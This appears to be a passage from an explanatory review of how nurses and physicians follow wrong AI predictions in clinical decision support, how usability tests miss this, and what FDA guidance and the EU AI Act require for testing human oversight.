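Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Nurses followed wrong predictions even when the annotated data did not support them. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker. These results are better evidence about explanations than the gaze data, because some conditions had no explanations. But they may partly reflect the design of this display, where the prediction appeared as a solid red bar that was much more prominent than the annotations.

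The physicians in London seem far more resistant to bad advice than these nurses, but the two studies are hard to compare. The physicians were practising doctors with at least two months' experience in intensive care, while nearly all the participants in the nurse study were students. The unsafe advice shown to the physicians was also deliberately extreme. They chose a dose before seeing the AI's, although judging first did not protect the physicians whose diagnostic aid became less accurate. The outcomes also differ, because stopping a dose is a yes-or-no decision, while a rating of concern can show partial influence like that seen in the physicians' prescriptions.

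Neither study asked participants whether the AI had made a mistake, so both judged whether people noticed only from their behaviour. The researchers in the nurse study conclude from further analyses that participants did not reliably recognise when predictions were right or wrong, and that neither laziness nor a deliberate decision to defer to the AI explains the results.

### Testing strong, mediocre and poor AI performance

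Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that an evaluation should report separately how people perform when the AI does well, moderately and badly. Suppose a tool gives helpful predictions for 90 of 100 patients, improving nurses' judgement by 60%, and misleading predictions for the other ten, worsening it by 110%. The average effect is

(90 × 60% − 10 × 110%) / 100 = +43%.

A hospital that saw only this average would probably buy the tool without learning that it makes nurses unable to recognise an emergency in one patient out of ten. With these numbers, the average stays positive until the AI misleads nurses about more than 35% of patients.

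Testing the AI alone would not reveal the problem either. In the nurse study, the algorithm did poorly on some cases that unaided nurses found easy. In theory, the two should have compensated for each other's weaknesses, but nurses who saw a misleading prediction lost their advantage on exactly those cases. The test should include mediocre predictions because they help show how wrong an AI can be before it becomes harmful.

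The researchers call their method Joint Activity Testing and have used it since 2020, mostly in studies with 20 to 30 participants. They acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than automated testing of an algorithm. They also acknowledge that no test before deployment can cover every situation, so they want evaluations to help professionals recognise and recover from unexpected failures, rather than only fixing the failures that a test finds.

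Their case for reporting the levels separately is convincing, but to decide whether to use a tool, a hospital also needs to know how often each level occurs among its own patients. A tool that misleads nurses about one patient in ten is very different from one that misleads them about one in 10,000, even if the effect on the nurse is the same each time.

### A usability test without a wrong prediction

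Ordinary usability tests measure whether people can operate a device. *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* (Oh, Kim and Jang, 2026) tested a screen that shows each patient's risk of cardiac arrest as a score from 0 to 100. The score has a white border up to 40, a yellow one up to 70 and a red one above that. After 15 minutes of training and a short break, 22 intensive care nurses did 18 tasks in a simulated nurse station.

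The overall success rate was 90%. A nurse succeeded by completing the task without help, even after difficulties or mistakes that they corrected themselves.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Check the patient's prediction score | 100% |
| Silence an alarm after confirming its status | 100% |
| Check an alarm's severity and the patient's breathing rate | 73% |
| Review the trend in the prediction score | 55% |
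| Set the thresholds for cardiac arrest alarms | 45% |

None of the 18 task descriptions includes a wrong prediction. If the screen had shown a score of 15, with a reassuring white border, for a patient whose heart was about to stop, a nurse who found the score and read "15" would still have completed the task. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure how many nurses would question a wrong score, and neither does their rating of the prediction feature's usefulness (4.2 out of 5).

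The test was still worth doing. Nurses who cannot find the trend are less likely to notice that a score has stayed low while the patient's breathing has worsened. Oh and colleagues traced the problem with the alarm thresholds to a hard-to-see button, which a designer can fix.

In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (Seelam, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five specialists who run heart-lung machines during surgery completed 84% of the tasks on a prototype with simulated AI advice. The researchers write that they did not assess how clinicians supervise an AI when its recommendations are uncertain or incorrect, and that usability tests in general do not capture how users adapt to a system's errors.

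Researchers could add a planted failure to the cardiac arrest test by showing each nurse a deteriorating patient with a low score and recording whether the nurse checks the patient or calls for help. They would also need to include stable patients with correctly low scores to measure how often nurses call for help unnecessarily.

### What US and EU rules ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration revised its main guidance on this kind of testing, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, in August 2026. The guidance recommends ways to reduce errors in the use of new devices. Research Collective, a consultancy, reports that the revision updated definitions and documentation but kept the core testing framework of the 2016 edition.

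Under that framework, as set out in FDA's 2016 edition, manufacturers should test the final design in realistic conditions with people who represent its actual users, generally at least 15 from each distinct group. Participants should perform every critical task, in which a user's error could cause serious harm. The test should be able to detect these errors even if users are unaware of them, and manufacturers should carefully consider rare situations where a mistake could cause serious harm.

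The recommendations on participants, tasks, training and realism do not mention planting errors in an AI's output. A manufacturer could reasonably treat a wrong prediction as one of the rare but dangerous situations, and "decide whether to act on the score" as a critical task. But it could also follow the recommendations with tasks like those in the cardiac arrest study, where nurses only had to find and read the score. A separate FDA guidance from May 2026 covers the human-factors information that manufacturers submit when they apply to sell a device. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, notes that it had not always been clear which types of device needed human-factors testing.

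Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses the problem more directly. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and disregard the output or stop the system. The article does not require planted errors or any particular test of whether overseers can do these things. The nurse researchers criticise it for requiring human oversight without examining how AI changes the judgement of the people who provide it.

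Medical early-warning systems are likely to fall under these rules. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* describes one in a Romanian hospital that is expected to count as high-risk. But the Act's duties for hospitals using such systems did not yet apply during the study.

A manufacturer that planted an error would need more than the FDA's usual minimum of 15 participants to estimate how often users miss it. If 15 users each saw one wrong prediction and all caught it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18% (0.82¹⁵ is about 0.05). With 22 users, the number in the cardiac arrest study, it could be as high as 13%. Showing each user several different wrong predictions would give a better estimate, though users who keep finding errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work.
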